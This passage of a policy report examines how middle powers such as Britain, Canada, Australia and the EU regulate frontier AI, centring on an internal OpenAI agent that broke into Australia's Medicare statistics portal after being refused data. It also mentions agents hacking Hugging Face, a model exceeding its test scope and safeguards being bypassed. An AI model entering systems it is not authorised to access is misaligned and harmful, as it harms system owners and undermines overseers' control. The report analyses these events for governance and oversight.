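Both texts remain open to new signatories. The table suggests that stronger declarations get less support from companies. The September leaders asked for mandatory testing, and no developer signed their declaration. The Paris commitments were softer, and the makers of two of the three strongest public models signed. Google, which makes the third, did not sign, and neither did Meta.

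Britain is absent from both lists, although it has the best testing institute of any middle power. It had already refused to sign the statement from an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The United States also refused, while China signed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 instead, and hopes the group will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI that November, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would matter much more than either declaration but would also be harder to get. Waiting a year is also a problem because a new model can beat the institute's hardest cyber test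 within months of the test's design.

### Canada's technology stability board

Canada wants a permanent AI safety body as well as declarations. In September Carney suggested an AI safety board similar to the Financial Stability Board, and Solomon discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

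The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and a few other financial centres. They monitor the financial system together and recommend rules. The board cannot fine a bank or bind a country, so its recommendations take effect only when members apply them at home. Each year, for example, it lists the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

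Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. Its current chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). According to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*, Bailey has also asked for more international testing and for access to the latest American models.

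Solomon said in September that the new board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to do, whereas the Financial Stability Board does not inspect banks. A body that tested models would need staff, computers and access to the models, which developers or the US government could withhold. A body that only recommended standards could start without any of these, but somebody would still have to apply the standards to developers. The American regulators on the Financial Stability Board supervise the largest American banks. If the United States stayed out of an AI board, no member would have similar power over Anthropic, Google or OpenAI in the companies' home country.

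IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece by a former OECD chief of staff, is more optimistic. It argues that governments can build institutions quickly when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both are good examples of speed, but the United States helped to found them, so they are poor evidence that a board could work without it.

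A cyber attack gave Canada's proposal more urgency. On 25 November, Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, learned of a breach in the website that exporters use to apply for permits, including permits for military goods. It took the system offline and restored it on 28 November. The breach affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026). The Treasury Board, which oversees government administration, said that unauthorised activity on federal networks had gone on for several weeks and that the attackers appeared to have used AI-enabled tools.

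On 3 December Solomon told reporters that setting up a global board had become "more urgent", but did not say whether other governments had agreed to it (Global News (2026)). He also announced C$2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study AI-enabled attacks and defences.

The attack on Canada's export permit system is a better argument for sharing warnings than for testing models before release. Canadian officials have not named the attackers, the model or the evidence that AI was involved. If the attackers used an open-weight model that was already available, a new testing board could not have recalled it. Warnings from other victims might have helped Canada notice the intrusion sooner. National Herald's *Cyber breach affects 125,000 documents on Canada’s export permit system* reports that Bell Canada confirmed on 17 November that an "agentic threat actor" had got into its systems.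 Burnham has said that AI tools helped attackers disrupt Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Nobody has shown that these attacks were connected. A board that could quickly find out whether they were connected would already be useful, and it would not need a developer's permission.

### Dependence on Washington

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release and, through Project Glasswing, offered it only to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the American government. The model had reportedly found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). There was a good case for giving defenders a head start, but a foreign hospital or power company outside the group had to rely on the chosen partners to find the flaws in its software and on the vendors to fix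 them. Britain's institute was able to test the model, but that access did not necessarily allow it to use the model to protect the country's networks.

The US government then began to intervene in who gets access. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter followed a warning from an American company. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards and gained access to the models' unrestricted hacking abilities.

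The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate them from other users at such short notice, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Fortune (2026).

American allies got no better treatment than other countries. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the ban applied to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan despite their intelligence agreements with Washington. For Britain and Canada, the ban came in the same month as the Five Eyes statement. It also coincidentally fell on the day Carney and Macron announced their agreement on classified information.

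Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not exempt Fable 5. At the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

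The legal basis may not last, because the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export and a court could decide that it is not one. Until then, a developer that refuses a "voluntary" review risks receiving a similar letter. Foreign customers are also at risk. The Toronto hospital from the first section, for example, could lose a model because of a decision in which Canada had no part.

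The White House Accord of 29 September is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Middle powers could benefit from better audits of the companies they depend on, but how much will depend on whether anyone outside Washington can read the audits.

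The American government does not always prevail over its allies. In September it asked developers to hold new models back from the British institute, but it dropped the request in October after talks with Britain.

### Whether middle powers can influence developers

Chatham House sets out four strategies for reducing dependence: specialising, aligning with one of the two leaders, pooling resources and hedging between suppliers. Each could also give a country some influence over developers.

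Specialising has the best record of giving middle powers influence. Britain specialised in testing, and developers strengthened their safeguards after its institute found ways around them. Developers give the institute access partly because its work is useful to them. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV. Sada El-Balad's *كندا* reports that Burnham has asked the institute to work with industry on international standards and has offered its expertise to other countries. If other countries adopt the institute's methods, Britain may influence how developers test their models even where it has no legal power over them. So far, its influence has not extended to decisions about whether to release a model, as with GPT-6.2 Astra.

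The events of June weaken the case for aligning with Washington, because its closest allies lost access to the same two models as everyone else. Alignment probably helped Britain reverse the September request, but the reversal only restored what Britain had before.

Hedging limits the damage when a supplier disappears. Customers who lost Fable 5 could fall back on Opus 4.8 or another company's model, so they lost some capability but not all access to AI. The News International reports that French and German intelligence agencies have turned to European companies, and Canada's stake in Cohere serves the same purpose. These moves have shown no sign yet of changing how any leading developer behaves. A developer would have to fear losing a lot of business before it changed course.

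*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by Yoshua Bengio and others in November 2025, calls on mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, data and talent. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) says that countries that can neither build frontier models nor get the hardware to train them will have to choose between "dependence and weakness". A shared model would make it easier for members to refuse another supplier's terms, but they would have to fund it for years before knowing whether it could compete.

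A coalition could also use what its members already have, most obviously their markets. A developer should accept a condition if complying would cost less than the profit it would lose by leaving the countries that impose it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing rule would cost a developer $350 million a year and that the developer makes $100 million in profit from each of six countries. A country that imposed the rule alone would lose the model. If all six imposed it, the developer would lose $600 million by leaving, so it would do better to comply. The coalition could lose two members and still succeed, but not three. Each member would be tempted to leave, because it could keep the model and perhaps attract a data centre that the others had deterred. If Washington punished compliance with measures that cost the developer another $300 million, the rule would fail even if all six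 stayed.

Italy provides an example of market leverage. In spring 2023 its privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it with clearer privacy information, a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. Italy therefore changed a leading developer's conduct, but it was enforcing EU law, and OpenAI had reason to expect similar action elsewhere in Europe. The changes were also easy for OpenAI to make. A developer would resist much harder if a regulator asked it to delay a new model by three months.

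In theory, chip supply seems to give middle powers their strongest influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory in AI processors. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports to China, largely at Washington's urging. Restricting exports to put pressure on American developers would be far riskier, because ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the United States legal grounds to interfere with its sales, and because the Dutch would be hurting one of their most valuable companies.

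Energy and talent have had smaller effects. Canada used companies' need for data centres to get promises about electricity prices and water, but none about the models that would run there. Britain's firmest promise of access to models comes from Google DeepMind, which is based in London. That may be a result of Britain's talent, though Google owns the company and could move work elsewhere.

Leicht and Ball would prefer middle powers to concentrate on adopting AI well and becoming more resilient to it, and Leicht has argued that middle powers cannot steer frontier development. The record mostly supports Leicht if steering means deciding what developers build and when they release it. No middle power is publicly known to have stopped or delayed the worldwide release of a frontier model, while the United States took two models off the market in one evening. Resilience also has the advantage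 of working against any attacker. Canada's export system, for example, needed better protection whether the attackers' model came from California or China.

Still, the argument understates what middle powers can gain without steering AI development. British testers helped make safeguards take hours rather than minutes to defeat, which protects people in every country. Adoption can also increase a country's exposure, because the more a government relies on one foreign model, the more it loses when Washington sends a letter. Leicht and Ball's advice therefore works best alongside some hedging. Most middle powers could afford to do more on resilience and testing. Canada may invest up to 800 times as much in Cohere as the C$2 million that Solomon announced after the attack, although the investment may pay for itself.

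A recent decision by Anthropic shows how hard it is to trace a government's influence on a developer. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a Monday that it was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety. Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier, and told a parliamentary committee that same Monday that the world was at a tipping point. Neither is reported to have said that their call led to the delay, and Anthropic may well have decided on it beforehand.

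## Why did Australia move from existing law to a proposed AI safety regulator?

In July 2026 Australia's government decided that existing law was not enough and promised AI legislation, mainly about data centres and artists' rights. In September it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website, and by November its plans also included safety duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. The break-in did little damage, but it showed that a foreign company's model could enter a government system, that the company could keep quiet about it for weeks, and that no Australian law clearly dealt with either. Most of the new regime has only been announced.

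### Guardrails proposed and shelved, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024 Australia was moving towards a general AI law, and the industry minister, Ed Husic, began consulting on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024) explains that organisations would have had to test a system before putting it on the market, monitor it afterwards, keep a human able to intervene, and let people challenge decisions made with AI. The proposal also covered general-purpose models whose uses nobody can fully foresee. But it dealt mainly with systems on the market, so it might not have covered an unreleased model running inside a company.

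In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails. It wanted the government to finish looking for gaps in existing law first, and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

Other experts gave the opposite advice in the same month. For the AI Legislation Stress Test, 64 people from universities, law firms and AI labs judged how well Australian law dealt with five threats from general-purpose AI. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that the vast majority found the law inadequate for all five. People who agree to take part in such an exercise are probably more worried than average, so this result is weak evidence. The lead author, Greg Sadler, made the stronger point that no regulator was responsible for the risks of the general-purpose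 models themselves, although nobody disputed that the medicines regulator should deal with AI in medical devices, or the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft.

The government sided with the Productivity Commission. Johnson (2025) reports in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government paused the guardrails when it released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, which gave business what it wanted. Australia would instead rely on technology-neutral laws, which regulate conduct or harm regardless of the tool used. The government asked existing regulators to report any gaps to the new AI Safety Institute and promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

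IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* collected reactions from both sides. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the decision to look for gaps before legislating, because AI has so many uses. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared the approach to regulating drones with road rules. She was concerned about AI agents and thought laws written for other things would miss most of their risks. Events the following June supported her view of agents, although a gap in the law on agents does not prove that Australia needed all ten guardrails.

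### The July 2026 reversal

On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that the government would legislate after all. That day it set up an Office of AI in his department to work on the Australian Standards for AI, which it expected Parliament to pass early in 2027. Baker McKenzie (2026) called the speech a significant shift from the December plan.

Albanese mainly wanted to protect national sovereignty, make data centres pay for their own power supply and make AI companies pay for Australian writing and music. These reasons had little to do with frontier risk. *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, quotes him warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". He said that dealing with AI one sector at a time had been natural at first,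 but that the country now needed a coordinated approach. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney was not surprised by the change, since voluntary standards plainly "aren't doing a lot".

Five days later, ministers published their consumer safety priorities. Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities* lists five:

- a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance
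- a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety at work
- consumer law on matters such as surveillance pricing and shopping by AI agents
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

These measures would protect people who use AI and people whose employers, shops or government use it on them. None deals directly with a developer's experiments overseas.

Parliament appointed a joint select committee on 20 August to examine AI's risks and opportunities and whether existing law was adequate, with a report due on 30 November. The government also consulted on the Standards until 9 October. Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) explains that the consultation paper was mostly about data centres but also suggested conditions for developers that train frontier models in Australia, which might include disclosing AI incidents to the authorities. The proposal would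 not have required this of developers that trained their models elsewhere, even if their agents caused an incident in Australia.

Legislation was therefore coming before any minister knew about the Medicare incident. More Australians also saw AI as a risk (44 per cent) than as an opportunity (17 per cent) in an August survey by JWS Research, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

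### The Medicare incident

The agent was an internal OpenAI model, without the usual safeguards of the company's public products, assigned to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site where researchers look up aggregated figures. Some reports say the site belongs to the health department, but it belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

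| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days after the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
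| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it publicly | 97 |

Press reports often date the breach to 18 June, which is also correct because 4 am on 19 June in Canberra was 11 am on 18 June in San Francisco. Some reports say that OpenAI notified Australia in mid-September. The tabled emails show that it did so on 10 September, but the Australian Signals Directorate did not hear until 15 September.

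The reports also differ on the number of websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September Albanese named three other sites that OpenAI's models might have interacted with. They belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the contact with them appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI confirmed to the joint select committee that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites.

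These figures can both be right if they count different things. Ministers have confirmed unauthorised access to one site, the Medicare portal, while OpenAI's count of five includes any site where its agents got data. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* refers to three government websites, which matches neither count. Marles's "entirely normal" is a little generous, since the agent had tried to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare before it stopped.

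On the Medicare portal, the agent accessed aggregated health statistics, internal file names, and parts of the site's program files and settings. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or login details, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

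Much of this reassurance comes from OpenAI. Services Australia checked its own logs against OpenAI's account of the breach, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, but the government has not published its full findings. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

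The bigger danger was that the vulnerability stayed open. OpenAI had a record of it by 12 August, and Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, at least 34 days later. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability within about ten hours, whereas before AI they took about two and a half years. There are no reports that anyone else exploited this one, but attackers might have exploited a similar delay in a more sensitive system.

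Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He apologised and said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. OpenAI had apologised publicly a week earlier, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after they hacked the American technology firm Hugging Face. By October, the review had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations worldwide and was costing more than US$500,000 a day.

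The Australian side was also slow because officials wanted to be certain before speaking. Services Australia's security staff spent several days confirming the vulnerability before they told other agencies. On 18 September, a briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute was not involved until the next day, when somebody in Gallagher's office asked about the institute and warned that "we will get asked when they were advised".

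### Why nobody was prosecuted

The offence closest to the facts is in section 478.1 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, which covers unauthorised access to restricted data (data protected by some form of access control). Prosecutors would have to prove that a person caused the access, intended to cause it and knew it was unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

OpenAI probably caused the access in the legal sense, because it set the agent running and the Code requires only that a person's conduct "substantially contributes" to the access. Being in California would have given OpenAI little defence, because the computer offences also cover conduct abroad that has its result in Australia.

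Intention and knowledge are much harder to prove. If a human researcher had been refused the data and had then broken in to get it, the refusals would be good evidence that the researcher knew the access was unauthorised. The agent met the same refusals and, as Albanese put it, "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". But a court cannot convict software, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI saw the refusals at the time. The staff had asked for research on medical spending.

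The Code does attribute intention to a company if its board or a senior manager authorised or permitted the offence, or if its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to it. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's culture met this test because it let a model run on the internet without its usual safeguards and did not monitor it. That would be an ambitious case, because carelessness is not the same as a culture of breaking the law. It would be easier to make after several similar incidents, when a company could no longer say that it did not know how its agents behave.

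No court or official body has publicly decided whether the hack broke the law. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics. The same article says that the agent got the data "without breaking any current law", but this is the journalist's wording, not a police finding. In October the government was still considering the question. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly respond in November when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically committed an offence. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution.

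OpenAI does not seem to have broken a reporting duty either. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but Services Australia held this data and there is no sign that any of it was personal. Australia's critical infrastructure rules require the operator of an affected system to report a cyber incident, within 12 hours in the most serious cases. These laws put the duty on the victim or the holder of the data, and here the victim did not know about the breach. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Parliament that notification was at their discretion.

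### The rapid review and its recommendations

On the day Albanese announced the breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference* describes the incident as misaligned activity by a non-public model during an internet research task. The reviewers were to assess whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement were enough to deter such incidents, and to examine reporting, information-sharing and the security of government systems. Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute all took part, so agencies involved in the slow response helped to review it.

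The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. It has withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. Several of the most important recommendations are only to "consider" or "explore" something, so accepting them commits the government to less than many headlines suggested.

The review recommends considering mandatory reporting within a fixed time for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents caused by agents. The effect of a deadline depends on when the clock starts. If developers had been required to report within 72 hours of finding an incident (an illustrative figure, since the government has not chosen one), OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before the company noticed the incident. A reporting rule alone could give companies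 a reason not to look for incidents, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents.

The government also needs to decide how to handle the reports. OpenAI's email sat in an inbox for about a day and a half, and its contents took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese has said that the Standards will require a "proper mode of notification". They will also need a sensible threshold for reporting, because OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs and a regulator that asked for every near miss might struggle to find the serious ones.

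Australia already has "limited use" protections for some cyber incidents, which restrict how regulators can use information against the company that volunteered it. Piper Alderman notes that Recommendation 4 of the review is for the government to explore similar protections for companies that report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but that ministers did not mention this when they announced the new duties.

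Unless companies have some protection from penalties over what they report, their lawyers may advise them to say as little as possible, but too much protection could let a company escape any penalty by confessing. The joint select committee tried to avoid both outcomes in its final report. Regulators could not base penalties on information that a company had to hand over, but they could investigate independently and penalise what they found, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). In the Medicare case, an independent investigation would have had little to start from without OpenAI's email. Head Topics reports that the government expects to protect companies that report in time, which seems sensible. Under that condition, OpenAI would have lost most of its protection by waiting four weeks.

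The review's most novel suggestion is a failure-to-prevent offence. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit a crime if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The recommendation also raises the possibility of criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The Attorney-General's Department, Home Affairs and the federal police are to consider the options.

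The new offence would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting a case like the Medicare one, because prosecutors would not have to prove that the company intended the access. Burke explained the reasoning by comparing AI to firearms, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a comparable offence for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

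The bribery offence depends on a crime committed by a human, and a model cannot commit a crime, so legislators would have to define "harmful conduct" themselves. A definition limited to injury or serious financial loss would exclude the Medicare breach, while one that covered any unauthorised access would include it but might also include many trivial incidents.

The word "developing" could also put the blame on the wrong party. The AI Security Institute was running Claude Mythos 5 when the model went beyond the scope of its British cyber test, but under the review's wording the charge would be against Anthropic, which built it. Anthropic could reply, probably correctly, that giving a government body a model for testing was a reasonable step. A well-drafted offence would also cover whoever runs the agent.

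### Six duties and a regulator

Also on 10 November, the government announced that it would put safety and security duties for frontier AI companies into the Standards. The companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
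- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond when the government updates its standards and rules

The clearest change since the incident is that every frontier company would have to meet the duties to operate in Australia, whereas the consultation paper's conditions covered only companies training models there.

The duties are deliberately unspecific about particular dangers. According to iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), the assistant minister Andrew Charlton had argued in a speech in Sydney on 8 October that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies are under competitive pressure, and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. The government would therefore set a standard for a company's safety process and leave the company to find, test and manage its own risks. Charlton compared this to workplace safety and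 banking supervision. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because bank supervisors have large staffs and long experience of recognising bad banks.

The new regulator would enforce the duties with what ministers call "significant penalties". Some reports suggest that it would also evaluate models, but Information Age reports more specifically that the AI Safety Institute would do this, which is the more likely arrangement. Ministers have not said whether the regulator could stop a company from releasing a model.

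| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Still unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six duties on frontier companies | The government has decided to legislate | Which companies and models count; the starting date |
| Safety regulator | The government has decided to propose one | Its budget, its staff and the size of the penalties |
| Incident reporting | A duty to notify "rapidly" is planned; a fixed deadline is under consideration | The deadline and the definition of an incident |
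| Protection for companies that report | Under consideration | Whether it will be in the bill |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | Under consideration | Any draft wording; whether executives could be liable |
| Rapid review | Finished, with all 18 recommendations accepted | The full report |

Dates for the legislation have varied. In July the government expected the Standards to become law early in 2027. *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, a UA.News summary of an ABC News report, says the government later aimed to introduce a bill by the end of 2026. In November Albanese said the Standards were due by the end of the year, but according to Reuters the bill will go to Parliament in 2027. On 2 December, Piper Alderman still described the Standards as proposed.

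The government has a nearer deadline for its own systems, with a stocktake of them all due by March, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The stocktake may do more than the regulator to prevent a repeat of the Medicare breach, because the portal involved was an old system that the government now wants to retire, and Kwon himself described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated".

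### Reactions from Parliament, industry and researchers

The main opposition party has so far supported stronger oversight, at least in committee. The joint select committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, both signed its letter of 12 October to Albanese. They asked for independent safety audits, reporting deadlines and monitoring of the risk that AI helps people make biological weapons. Each of the government's six duties reflects a recommendation in the letter. This is a good sign for a bill, but Liberal senators have not yet had to vote on criminal penalties.

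The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations and in some respects goes further than the government. It proposes that evaluators work inside developers with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. These evaluators would see what models do inside a company before release, and could have uncovered the Medicare breach much earlier. Developers that train overseas could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on access negotiated by other governments, and the US government interrupted even Britain's access in September. The committee also took evidence that export controls, including those of close allies, can cut off Australia's access to models.

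OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. Anthropic also said it had looked for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none. The companies' support is useful, but it was easy to give. They gave it in October, before the government published the proposal for a criminal offence, and it would have been hard for OpenAI to oppose mandatory reporting on the day it apologised for reporting late.

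The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for staff able to test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. This is a fair question because the AI Safety Institute has a small budget, and the committee has recommended giving it more money.

Rebecca Johnson, the critic of the December plan, wants evaluators to examine how an agent completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that she would require companies to provide regular updates on such evaluations to operate in Australia. Examining the process matters because a test that checked only the Medicare agent's answer about medical spending could have given it full marks.

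## What duties for frontier AI have other middle powers put into law?

Australia's six duties are still proposals. Among the other middle powers, South Korea and the members of the EU have statutes that put safety duties on developers of the largest models, but only the EU can impose fines large enough to matter to them. Japan's AI statute has no penalties. Britain and Canada have bills that touch on frontier AI, but the British bill is about cyber security and the Canadian bills are about online harm and privacy.

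Most of these laws would have done little about the Medicare break-in, which is a good test for them because it involved a foreign developer, an unreleased model and a company that said nothing about it for four weeks after finding out.

### The European Union: the AI Act and its code of practice

France and Germany rely on the EU's AI Act rather than national statutes to regulate frontier models. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, so the French government cannot enforce them leniently against Mistral or fine OpenAI under them if it thinks the Commission is too slow.

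The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, along with provisions setting up the bodies that enforce them (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against attack.

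Providers must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission, so it learns of the model before the developer has finished it. None of the other four jurisdictions seems to have an equivalent requirement.

The Act states these duties in a few lines. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign have to convince the AI Office in some other way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission says most relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it.

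The safety chapter gives deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, counted from when the company becomes aware of it:

- two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cyber security breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

If OpenAI's agent had broken into a French health agency's website rather than Medicare's, a five-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the breach to the AI Office by 17 August, because its security team had a record of it by 12 August. The company actually emailed Australia on 10 September. OpenAI might have argued that the breach wasn't "serious", since Services Australia rated the impact as low. It might also have argued that the Act didn't apply, because the model was internal and the Act regulates models that a company puts on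 the European market. The duty to notify the Commission about models in development suggests that some obligations start before release, but it is less clear how far they extend to a model that the company never intends to sell.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring the rules. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that it gained the powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is whichever is higher of a fixed sum and a share of the provider's worldwide annual turnover:

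maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A hypothetical developer with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Britain's AI Security Institute has neither power, although it probably knows more about the models than the Commission does.

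The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters are, and that the EU can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. A similar power might have helped British Columbia's privacy commissioner in the dispute over OpenAI's documents.

The AI Office calls its private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice, and plans to turn to its formal powers, including fines, where those are not enough. This is a sensible start for such new rules, but outsiders cannot see how hard the office is pushing providers. The office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate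 and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Lawfare had pointed out during the negotiations that the proposed delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over these models. Those powers took effect on 2 August. The developer of a frontier model therefore has enforceable duties now, while an employer that uses the model to sort job applications has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules.

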